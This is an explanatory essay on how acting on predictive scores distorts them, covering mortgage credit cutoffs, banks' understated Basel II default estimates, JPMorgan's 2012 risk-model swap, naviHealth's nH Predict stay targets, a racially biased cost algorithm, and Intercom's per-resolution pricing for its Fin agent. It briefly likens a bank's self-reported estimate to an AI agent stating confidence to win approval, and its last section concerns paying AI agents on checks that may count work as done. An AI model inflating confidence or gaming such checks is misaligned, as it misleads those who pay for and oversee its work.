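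*Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2011) gives a strong answer to this. At least 18% of the loans in its main sample for 2003 to 2007 belonged to both Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac and private investors at different times, so the markets were not separate. The jumps at 620 also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had collapsed. In the single-lender data that Keys and colleagues used in their reply, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at 620, from over 90%, while the default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12%. It is hard to believe that such a small change in the chance of a sale nearly doubled defaults.

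Bubb and Kaufman seem to be right that the gap in defaults at 620 is not good evidence that selling loans made lenders careless. Their objection doesn't apply to the evidence of the default model's errors, because that test doesn't use the cutoff. Both sides also agree that lenders looked less carefully at loans above 620, and that loans just above it defaulted more often than loans just below. Because people were acting on the score, a higher score near the cutoff meant a riskier loan.

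### Borrowers, lenders and buyers

There is little evidence that borrowers caused the damage by raising their scores without becoming safer, for example by paying off a credit card for a month before applying. That would be an adversarial effect. A temporarily inflated score should drop soon after the borrower gets the loan. In separate data, Rajan and colleagues found such drops more often among borrowers with high scores, whereas the default model failed worst for those with low scores. Keys and colleagues found no difference in such drops between borrowers above and below 620.

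*Liar's Loan?*, a study of a major national bank's loans from 2004 to 2008, found that borrowers did falsify other information on loans with little documentation, especially when they applied through a broker. This is what one would expect, since a borrower needs months to change a credit history but only seconds to overstate an income that nobody will check.

There is better evidence that lenders stopped looking beyond the score. This is also an adversarial effect from the buyers' point of view, but unlike ordinary gaming, it did not require anyone to raise a score. Lenders dropped the inquiries that had always accompanied the score, and the old statistics had implicitly depended on those inquiries. Under Bubb and Kaufman's history, the effect at the 620 line itself is causal in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because lenders changed what the score meant by following a rule that Fannie Mae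 and Freddie Mac had set for its use.

Pricing on hard information alone causes a regressional error at worst. Some borrowers are riskier than their scores suggest and some are safer, and a model fitted to past loans allows for that mixture. If ordinary noise had been the problem, the model would have failed in 1999 and 2000 too. Pricing on the score did harm indirectly, by removing lenders' reason to collect other information. There may also have been an extremal effect, as buyers took on more loans with high loan-to-value ratios and little documentation than the old data contained. Rating agencies were slow to notice. In pools from 2005 and 2006, the cushion protecting the safest bonds from losses bore little relation to how badly the default model had underestimated the risk. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after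 the crisis had begun.

### A choice of two scores

Lenders now have another way to get a higher score without any change in the borrower. VantageScore 4.0, a rival to FICO, comes from a company owned by the three national credit bureaus. In September 2026 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, ended a limited rollout and let all lenders use it for loans they sell to the two companies, as Liezel Once (2026) reported in *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*. Lenders may still use the older "classic" FICO score. According to Sinnock (2026), in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had yet to adopt a newer version, FICO 10T, in late September, while the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, was moving towards adopting it in 2027.

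Use of VantageScore 4.0 has grown quickly. On a single day in August, two big lenders, UWM and Rocket, each used it for more than 30% of the loans they sent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, according to *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag* (Finkelstein, 2026). By late November, its share of the mortgage securitisation market had passed 20%, according to *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). But in *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026), a veteran of 44 years in the industry warns that the score will take a long time to become standard.

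The agency's director, Bill Pulte, presents the change as an attack on a monopoly, but it can also be defended on accuracy. *How a credit veteran wants brokers to think about VantageScore 4.0* (Sexton, 2026) reports that the gains in accuracy depend partly on "trended" data, which show how a person's balances have changed over time, and on how the model scores people with few credit accounts. If VantageScore 4.0 estimates the risk of some of these borrowers more accurately, their higher scores are deserved.

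If the seller of a loan can see both scores and submit the higher one, the submitted score will tend to overstate the borrower's standing. Suppose each score differs from the borrower's true standing by a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the two errors are independent. Submitting the higher score then adds about 11 points on average. If a better price starts at 700, a borrower whose true standing is 692 has a 34% chance of reaching it with one score and a 57% chance with the higher of two. Both scores draw on the same credit files, so their errors are correlated and the real gain would be smaller. This is the same mechanism as resubmitting a merged file until the evaluator passes it, which Manheim and Garrabrant would class as a non-causal cobra effect.

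The buyers could allow for this if they knew how lenders had chosen. Sinnock reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have unified their pricing for the two scores. If a 700 on one scale carries more risk than a 700 on the other, a lender would gain under this pricing by picking the scale that makes its loans look safer.

It isn't clear how often lenders pick between scores. In September, 37% of the applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore 4.0 score, according to Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*, well above the score's share of securitised loans in November. The gap could arise because lenders order both scores and often submit FICO, or because of the delay between an application and a securitisation. The closest thing to direct evidence concerns the number of credit reports a lender orders, which doesn't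 change how risky the borrower is. According to Finkelstein (2026), in *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up*, Bank of America Securities found that using reports from two bureaus instead of the usual three raises consumers' scores under either model.

Repayment records will show whether loans with a hand-picked score default more often. With the 24-month window that Rajan and colleagues used, the first results for loans from September 2026 will arrive in late 2028. The results will be much easier to interpret if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collect both scores for every loan, including the one the lender chose not to use.

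## Banks' own default estimates in capital rules

Under the Basel II international rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a large bank can calculate its own credit scores, whereas buyers of subprime mortgages relied on scores calculated by others. The bank's score is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. It helps determine how much capital the bank needs, so the bank gains when the score is low. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Shareholders usually want a bank to hold as little capital as possible, because the same profit is then a higher return on their investment.

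Like the mortgage model's output, this estimate is an inverted confidence score, since a lower value means more confidence that the borrower will repay. There is no threshold to cross, so any reduction in the estimate reduces the capital the bank must hold. The bank also reports its own score, as an AI agent does when it states its confidence to win approval.

### From an estimate to a capital requirement

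The first Basel rules, from 1988, required capital worth 8% of a corporate loan, regardless of the company's financial health. Basel II kept a version of this flat rule, known as the standard approach, but also let banks use internal ratings if their supervisor approved the models. In the basic version of the internal ratings approach, the bank estimates only the probability of default. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

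The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the formula that turns these estimates into capital. The Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, wanted banks to have enough capital for all but the worst year in a thousand. The requirement per euro of lending is

K = (LGD × N(x) − LGD × PD) × m, where x = (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R).

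PD is the estimated probability of default, and LGD is the share of the loan that the bank would lose if the borrower defaults. N converts a number of standard deviations on the normal curve into a probability, and G does the reverse. R measures how closely borrowers' finances follow the economy, and m adjusts for the length of the loan.

Suppose a bank estimates a 1% probability of default for a large company and uses the standard values of 45% for LGD and two and a half years for the length of the loan. The formula gives an R of 0.193 and an N(x) of 14.0%, so a default rate of 1% in an average year becomes 14% in the terrible year. If the bank loses 45% of each loan that defaults, it would lose 6.31% of what it had lent. Its income should cover the expected loss of 0.45%, which leaves 5.86%. Multiplying by m, which is 1.26 here, gives 7.39%, or €7.39 million of capital for a loan of €100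 million.

The Committee also published the results as a table, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). A bank multiplies each loan by its risk weight and needs capital worth 8% of the total.

| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Capital for a €100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00% | 114.86% | €9.19 million |
| 1.00% | 92.32% | €7.39 million |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | €5.57 million |
| 0.10% | 29.65% | €2.37 million |
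| 0.05% | 19.65% | €1.57 million |

If the bank reports a default probability of 0.5% instead of 1% for the same loan, it frees €1.82 million of capital, enough to support another €33 million of loans at the 0.5% estimate. Required capital is most sensitive to the estimate for the safest borrowers. Lowering an estimate from 0.10% to 0.05% saves €0.80 million, slightly more than lowering one from 2% to 1.5%.

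The Basel Committee chose the demanding one-in-a-thousand standard partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates. The standard helps with accidental errors, but banks still benefit from making low estimates.

### The same company under two sets of rules

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested whether German banks responded to this reward. They used the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45, mostly the largest, had adopted internal ratings. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years these banks had some loans under the new approach and others still under the standard one. The banks reported default estimates for both groups, but only the estimates for loans under the new approach affected their capital requirements.

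The averages for 2008 to 2012 show the difference.

| | Loans still under the standard approach | Loans under internal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated default rate | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Risk weight implied by the estimates | 59% | 49% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Banks' default estimates were about a third too low for loans where the estimates affected capital requirements, and slightly too high for loans where they did not. For the loans where they affected capital requirements, the estimates were too low in all five years. The gap was widest in 2008, when banks predicted defaults on 1.5% of these loans and borrowers defaulted on 3.1%.

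The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for companies that borrowed from two banks in the same year, with one loan under each approach. Loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them, so both banks were estimating the probability of the same event. The estimates that counted towards capital were 22–29% lower than the others. At the median estimate of 0.38%, correcting for this gap would raise the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

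The largest proportional errors were for the borrowers that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. In the quarter with the highest estimates, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the reported one. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. About €24 billion of the increase would have come from the quarter with the lowest estimates.

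Banks don't seem to have lowered their old estimates, a change that supervisors would have noticed. Estimates did not change significantly when a loan relationship moved to the new approach. The problem was in new lending. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform had understated defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Loans under the standard approach showed no such difference. One plausible explanation is soft information, the kind that mortgage lenders stopped collecting. A loan officer can leave doubts about a company's managers out of the rating, and the approved model will then produce a low estimate without anyone having altered the model.

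### What the banks may have known

The interest rates suggest that banks knew some of their default estimates were too low. Banks charged more for loans under internal ratings, even when they lent to the same company in the same year. If they had considered these borrowers safer, they would probably have charged them less.

The evidence is indirect, because the register doesn't record interest rates. Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment patterns and company accounts, but could do so for only 11,759 of nearly 300,000 yearly loan records. Interest rates also depend on more than default risk, such as how much competition a bank faces.

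A more innocent explanation is that banks win business from the borrowers they overrate. Suppose a company has a 1% probability of default and three banks estimate it at 0.7%, 1.0% and 1.3%. Their estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic bank offers the best terms and gets the loan, so the register shows 0.7%. This is a regressional effect, which can occur without dishonesty. Behn and colleagues can't rule it out, though it fits poorly with the higher interest rates. They also stress that they are not alleging outright fraud.

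For the same company in the same year, banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities. This pattern is harder to explain innocently, because luck in winning loans would not obviously produce it and a bank close to its regulatory minimum has a particular reason to want low estimates.

### Large banks that shared the same loans

The same pattern appears in American data. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. They used default estimates that US supervisors had collected from fifteen very large banks, some of them foreign, and compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. The data covered 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013.

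One bank's default estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, with estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point less in their main capital ratio. Across whole loan portfolios, the difference between banks with little capital and banks with plenty could reach one percentage point.

Banks with little capital might simply be more relaxed about risk, so Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time. The relationship remained. It was stronger for private companies, about which there is less public information to contradict a low estimate. But the study compares banks' estimates only with those of other banks, so it doesn't show whose were closest to the actual default rate. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates didn't yet determine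 their capital requirements.

The two studies differ on which borrowers' risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues expected the largest understatement for safe borrowers, because the capital curve is steepest there, and found it. Plosser and Santos found that banks with little capital lowered their estimates most for risky borrowers. They explain this by the same curve, because where it is flatter, a bank must lower its estimate further to save the same amount of capital. If the curve can explain both results, neither is strong evidence of a motive. The link between understatement and scarce capital is more convincing because both studies found it.

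### Collapse or bias?

Six years before Basel II took effect in Germany, the economist Jón Daníelsson stated a corollary to Goodhart's law in *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2001): "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." He was concerned less with shaded estimates than with how banks respond to risk forecasts. Unlike a weather forecast, a risk forecast can change the risk if many banks act on it together. During the Russian crisis of 1998, many institutions had similar models and risk limits. When prices became more volatile, they breached their limits at the same time and sold the same assets, which made prices fall further.

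German banks' default models still ranked loans by risk. When the loans were divided into four equal groups by estimated default risk, each higher-risk group had a higher actual default rate. The models for loans under internal ratings were somewhat better at separating future defaulters from other borrowers than the models for loans under the standard approach. This shows that the estimates still contained useful information, but not that regulation improved the models, because supervisors had approved the better ones first. The difference in error between loans under the two approaches was fairly steady, at 1.6 percentage points in 2008 and 1.0 in 2012, whereas the mortgage model's error grew from 4 points to more than 25.

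The evidence therefore suggests that the estimates are biased rather than no longer informative about default. A supervisor can correct a steady bias by raising the estimates to match past defaults, but the correction would have to be much larger for apparently safe borrowers than for risky ones, and banks that expected it might lower their estimates further to compensate. Some information also seems to have been lost. Plosser and Santos found that the estimates of banks with little capital did less to explain the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the banks set rates using knowledge they had left out of their reports.

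Data on individual corporate loans can't test Daníelsson's own mechanism, which concerns what happens when many banks sell at once in a crisis.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

Daníelsson also warned that banks could manipulate value-at-risk, a measure of possible trading losses. A 95% value-at-risk of $10 million means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million only 5% of the time, but it does not measure how much more. In an example that he credits to Marco Avellaneda, a $100 bond pays $2 with a probability of 99% and loses its whole value with a probability of 1%. A bank that buys a hundred different bonds like this has a 95% value-at-risk of $106. If it puts the same $10,000 into just one of the bonds, the measure shows no loss, because a 1% chance of losing everything lies beyond the 5% cutoff. A trader with a limit on value-at-risk would therefore have a reason to choose the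 single bond, even though it is more dangerous.

In 2012, JPMorgan ended a breach of its risk limits by changing its risk model rather than its positions. Its Chief Investment Office had built up a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. In January the office exceeded both its own value-at-risk limit and the bank-wide one. According to the US Senate's investigation, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), analysts had concluded that the existing model overstated risk, and the bank hurriedly adopted another late that month. The portfolio's value-at-risk immediately fell by 50%, which ended the breach, and the office went on to make substantially riskier trades. The bank eventually lost about $6 billion.

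The old model may have been too cautious, and a better model can properly give a lower number. But the portfolio did not become safer on the day the number halved, and the breach of the limit gave the bank a reason to prefer whichever model gave a lower risk estimate. This is close to the most direct causal effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, like the manager who sets a favoured supplier's scores to 0.95. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* reports that the bank's regulator had received notice of hundreds of breaches of its risk rules. At the Senate hearing, an official from the regulator agreed that the new measurements should have been a red flag.

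### Why regulators kept internal models

The main argument for internal models is that the flat rule is also a poor proxy. If every corporate loan requires the same capital, a bank can earn more on that capital by lending to riskier companies at higher interest rates. Critics pointed this out soon after the 1988 rules appeared. The Financial Services Forum, which represents large American banks and so has an interest in the outcome, argues that a bank can prudently fund a loan to a safer borrower with less equity. Under the formula, risk weights do rise with risk, from 14% for the safest large companies in the Committee's table to 238% for the riskiest.

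The German reform partly worked as intended. Banks that adopted internal ratings increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and favoured companies with low estimated risk. Those were also the companies whose risk they understated most. Behn and colleagues don't assess whether the extra lending was worth the lower capital.

Regulators have tried to keep the models while limiting what banks can gain from them. One safeguard is supervisory review. German banks had to use a model internally for three years before supervisors approved it, and then validate it every year. These checks didn't prevent the understatement, partly because supervisors examined hundreds of models one at a time and couldn't see the interest rates. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a more thorough review that included more than 200 on-site examinations.

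Another check is backtesting, which compares past estimates with actual defaults. The disclosure templates of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) include a backtest for each portfolio. Backtesting is the closest thing here to verified delivery, but it works slowly for safe borrowers because they rarely default. If a bank has 100 borrowers whose true default probability is 0.53%, and defaults are independent, there is a 59% chance that none will default in a given year. An estimate of 0.06% would then look fine. Pooling many banks and years, as Behn and colleagues did, makes the error much easier to see.

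The bluntest safeguard is the output floor, which international regulators agreed in 2017. It stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If a bank made only unsecured loans to unrated large companies, which have a standard risk weight of 100%, its average risk weight could not fall below 72.5%. The bank in the earlier example could still save capital by lowering its estimate from 1% to about 0.55%, where the floor would take effect. Below that point, neither a lower estimate nor a genuinely safer loan would reduce its capital requirement, so the old incentive to choose riskier loans would return.

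The EU began to phase in the floor in January 2025. The floor is 55% for 2026 and is scheduled to reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor may use a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% for an unrated company if the bank's own estimate of the default probability is no higher than 0.5%. Hardly any of the German companies in Behn and colleagues' sample had an external rating. For borrowers like these, the limit on what a bank can gain from a low estimate depends in part on whether that same estimate is above 0.5%.

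Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version to January 2027, with the full 72.5% also due in 2030. After the financial crisis, the United States required its largest banks to calculate capital under both approaches and meet the higher requirement, which amounts to a stricter floor of 100%. In 2023 US regulators proposed to stop using banks' own models for credit risk, but after heavy opposition from the industry, the Federal Reserve announced in 2024 that it would revise the plan.

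## Predicted days of care and predicted cost in US health care

Two well-documented American systems made predictions about patients' care. One predicted the number of days and the other predicted the cost. Neither prediction is a confidence score, because neither is an estimate of how likely the system is to be right. A health insurer that underestimates how many days of care a patient needs may never discover the error, because it can stop paying on the predicted day, whereas a bank that underestimates a borrower's risk eventually finds out through defaults.

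### How nH Predict estimates a stay

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a hospital stay if the patient needs daily skilled nursing or therapy. More than half of those eligible get these benefits through a private insurer, under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum per member, so the insurer gains when care costs less. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a nursing-home stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average in 2022, while 30 days of home visits cost about $1,907.

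A company called naviHealth manages this kind of care for insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought it in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023) describe naviHealth's prediction tool, nH Predict, in a series for the health news site STAT. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar patients in a database of six million and estimates how much therapy the patient will need, how long the stay will last and when it should end.

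The estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

The tool estimates how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that "length of stay is not some biological variable", because some people leave when they can no longer pay, and others have family to help them and leave early. Traditional Medicare charges patients part of the cost after 20 days, which gives them a reason to leave then regardless of their condition. The records can also overstate need,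 because nursing homes long profited from keeping patients. Even an accurate average is too short for anyone who recovers more slowly than average. When Ross and Herman asked, naviHealth could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy.

### A target of one per cent

Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days for 2022, and narrowed it to less than 1% for 2023. If the tool allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay no more than 101 days in total.

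Former case managers said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for failing to meet performance goals, including this target, though she had also missed paperwork deadlines. In messages from 2021, employees complained that physician reviewers had ended payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. Several former employees found the prediction useful and objected only to how managers used it.

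UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It describes the tool as a guide for planning care and says the 1% target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to individual patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the case and decides.

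Both accounts could be true, because a physician can make every denial while the prediction influences which patients the physician reviews and when. A coordinator who would miss a target by approving more days has a reason to refer the case instead. The documents are good evidence that this pressure existed, but they don't show how often it changed a decision, and there are too few interviews with former employees to tell.

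### Denials before admission

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They found that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, had become much more likely to refuse requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility.

| Year | UnitedHealthcare | Humana | CVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% | 7.1% | 18.8% |
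| 2020 | 4.1% | 4.5% | 19.0% |
| 2021 | 7.3% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| 2022 | 12.6% | 6.3% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% over the same period. The figures in the table cover requests to enter a facility, so they can't be used to test the claim that naviHealth cut stays short after patients were admitted.

It is also unclear how much nH Predict contributed to the increase. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 describes a coordinator running the tool on hospital patients "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions. One current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth used the tool to screen requests until the summer of 2023.

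Of the other two insurers, CVS had a higher denial rate than UnitedHealthcare every year. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, but its denial rate was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. Hiring naviHealth evidently did not always raise denials, although insurers may have given it different instructions.

A denial rate doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Federal inspectors reviewed a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. The review checked the decisions directly, but the denials predate most of UnitedHealthcare's increase, and the review doesn't isolate the effect of any algorithm.

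### The Lokken lawsuit

In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of physicians' judgement to deny care. They also allege an error rate of 90%, on the grounds that more than nine in ten appealed denials were reversed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't establish the error rate for all denials. According to *Refusal of Recovery*, patients appealed fewer than one in ten denied Medicare Advantage requests in 2022.

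In February 2025 a judge let part of the case go ahead, as Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*. The judge ruled that federal Medicare law displaced several of the claims, but not those for breach of contract. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The remaining question is whether the company kept that promise, which the court can decide without ruling on whether the predictions were accurate.

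The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid its care coordinators. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code. The case may therefore reveal how managers used the predictions but not how accurate the predictions were. The magistrate judge left the central dispute, whether the tool decides coverage, for later.

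In its latest rulings, on 1 September 2026, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, UnitedHealth Group admits that Gene Lokken's records show a broken leg and ankle and that his plan did not cover his care after the denial. It denies nearly all the other allegations. At that point the court had neither certified a class, which the plaintiffs need to represent other patients, nor found that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care.

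### How enforcing a prediction makes it look accurate

Suppose five similar patients need 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 days of nursing home care. A tool that predicts the average predicts 20 days for each of them and is wrong by six days on average. Suppose the insurer then stops paying on day 20 and everyone still in the nursing home leaves. The recorded stays are 10, 15, 20, 20 and 20 days. The average error falls to three days, and three of the five predictions look exactly right, including those for the two patients who left too early.

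If the developer refits the tool to these records, it will predict the new average, 17 days. Enforcing 17 days as the limit lowers the average to 15.2 days, and the next round lowers it to 14.1. The prediction keeps falling towards 10 days, the time the fastest-recovering patient needs. Once it gets there, everyone leaves on day 10 and the recorded error is zero.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that result from using it. The 10-day prediction is stable in this sense, although it is wrong for four out of five patients.

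A naviHealth case manager who met the 1% target would have produced records that nearly matched the tool's predicted total, whether or not the patients were ready to leave. There is no public evidence that naviHealth refitted the tool to stays it had shortened, but it is plausible. A spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the database includes the care of other Medicare Advantage members. Their insurers may have limited their stays too.

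Some stays lasted longer than predicted. A naviHealth supervisor told staff that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays in the first several months of 2023. Some patients also stayed on at their own expense. UnitedHealthcare's algorithm predicted a 15-day stay for Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg. She stayed for nearly three months, and her bill came to almost $40,000, which a judge later ruled should be paid in full. The prediction would appear far off in a database that recorded her whole stay, but nearly right in one that recorded only the days her insurer initially covered.

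This is a causal effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because the insurer's intervention changes the relationship between the prediction and the patient's need. It is harder to detect than the mortgage default model's failure, because stricter enforcement by staff brings actual stays closer to nH Predict's predictions, which makes the tool look more accurate.

A fair test needs an outcome that the insurer doesn't set, such as whether patients return to hospital or can dress themselves a month later. *Refusal of Recovery* cites studies in which Medicare Advantage patients received less of this care than patients in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, so shorter stays are not necessarily harmful. But such studies mostly use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth and tightened the targets, and a good average can hide harm to the patients who need the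 longest stays.

### Predicted cost as a measure of illness

Four years before he commented on nH Predict, Obermeyer studied an algorithm whose target was wrong from the start. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that helped hospitals choose patients for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Press reports identified the maker as Optum, the UnitedHealth division that bought naviHealth in 2020.

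The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care in the next year. Cost is a tempting proxy for need because sick people usually cost more and insurers already have the figures. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and it asked doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th percentile.

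Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare the health of patients with equal scores. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes than white patients with the same score.

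The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer access to care, lower trust in doctors and differences in how doctors treat Black patients may all contribute to this gap.

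To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target, and looked at who came out in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% |
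|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital admissions | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused much of the disparity, since everything else stayed the same. A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates how ill they are.

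This algorithm's failure did not require any patient or hospital to game it. It was not a Goodhart effect in the strict sense, because the score's link to illness had always differed between the two groups, and acting on the score did not weaken that link. Recalibrating the algorithm on later costs would not have helped, since its cost predictions were already sound.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The trial doesn't show which version hospitals used afterwards.

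In October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate. In their 2021 guide, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer and others advise organisations to compare what an algorithm predicts with what they want to know. A 2024 federal rule forbids health care providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about care. It also requires them to look for tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age. Looking only for race would have missed UnitedHealth's algorithm, because race was not one of its inputs.

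### What Medicare requires before a denial

Since January 2024, rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay but may not end care because of that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient's condition.

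The insurer must also apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. It may use its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and they must rest on medical evidence. It can refuse care in a particular setting, such as a nursing home, only if the patient doesn't meet the criteria for care there. Slow progress alone doesn't justify a denial, because Medicare also covers skilled care that keeps a patient's condition from getting worse. Under these rules, a patient who still needs daily intravenous antibiotics in a nursing home can't lose coverage just because similar patients had gone home by that point in their stay.

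The rule against relying on a prediction is difficult to enforce. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted that CMS guidance from February 2024 doesn't explain how insurers should stop a predicted length of stay from influencing the clinician's assessment. It recommended that insurers disclose how they use such tools and write rules to protect reviewers from undue influence. CMS had already declined to make insurers report which AI tools they used in these decisions, judging that the benefit did not justify the effort. CMS can catch some wrongful denials through audits in which physicians re-examine refused requests, but the subcommittee warned that these audits might cover too few cases to deter insurers. They also miss patients who went home on the predicted day without asking to stay.

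## Paying AI agents when a check reports the work as done

Intercom sells an AI customer-service agent, Fin, that answers questions by chat and email. Businesses pay $0.99 for each conversation that ends in a "resolution", which Intercom counts when the customer asks for no further help after Fin's last answer. Intercom therefore charges for customers who leave without complaint, much like the patients Medicare's audits miss, who go home without protest. A resolution is a pass-or-fail verdict, not a confidence score, but paying on it relies on a similar regularity, since customers who stop writing have usually got what they needed.

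### Confirmed and assumed resolutions

A customer confirms a resolution by replying with something like "That helped". If the customer leaves without replying, Intercom assumes a resolution, even if the customer left out of frustration with the answer, according to its help page. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person, or if Fin's last message was a clarifying question. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, but that rule doesn't cover a customer who phones instead or switches to another company.

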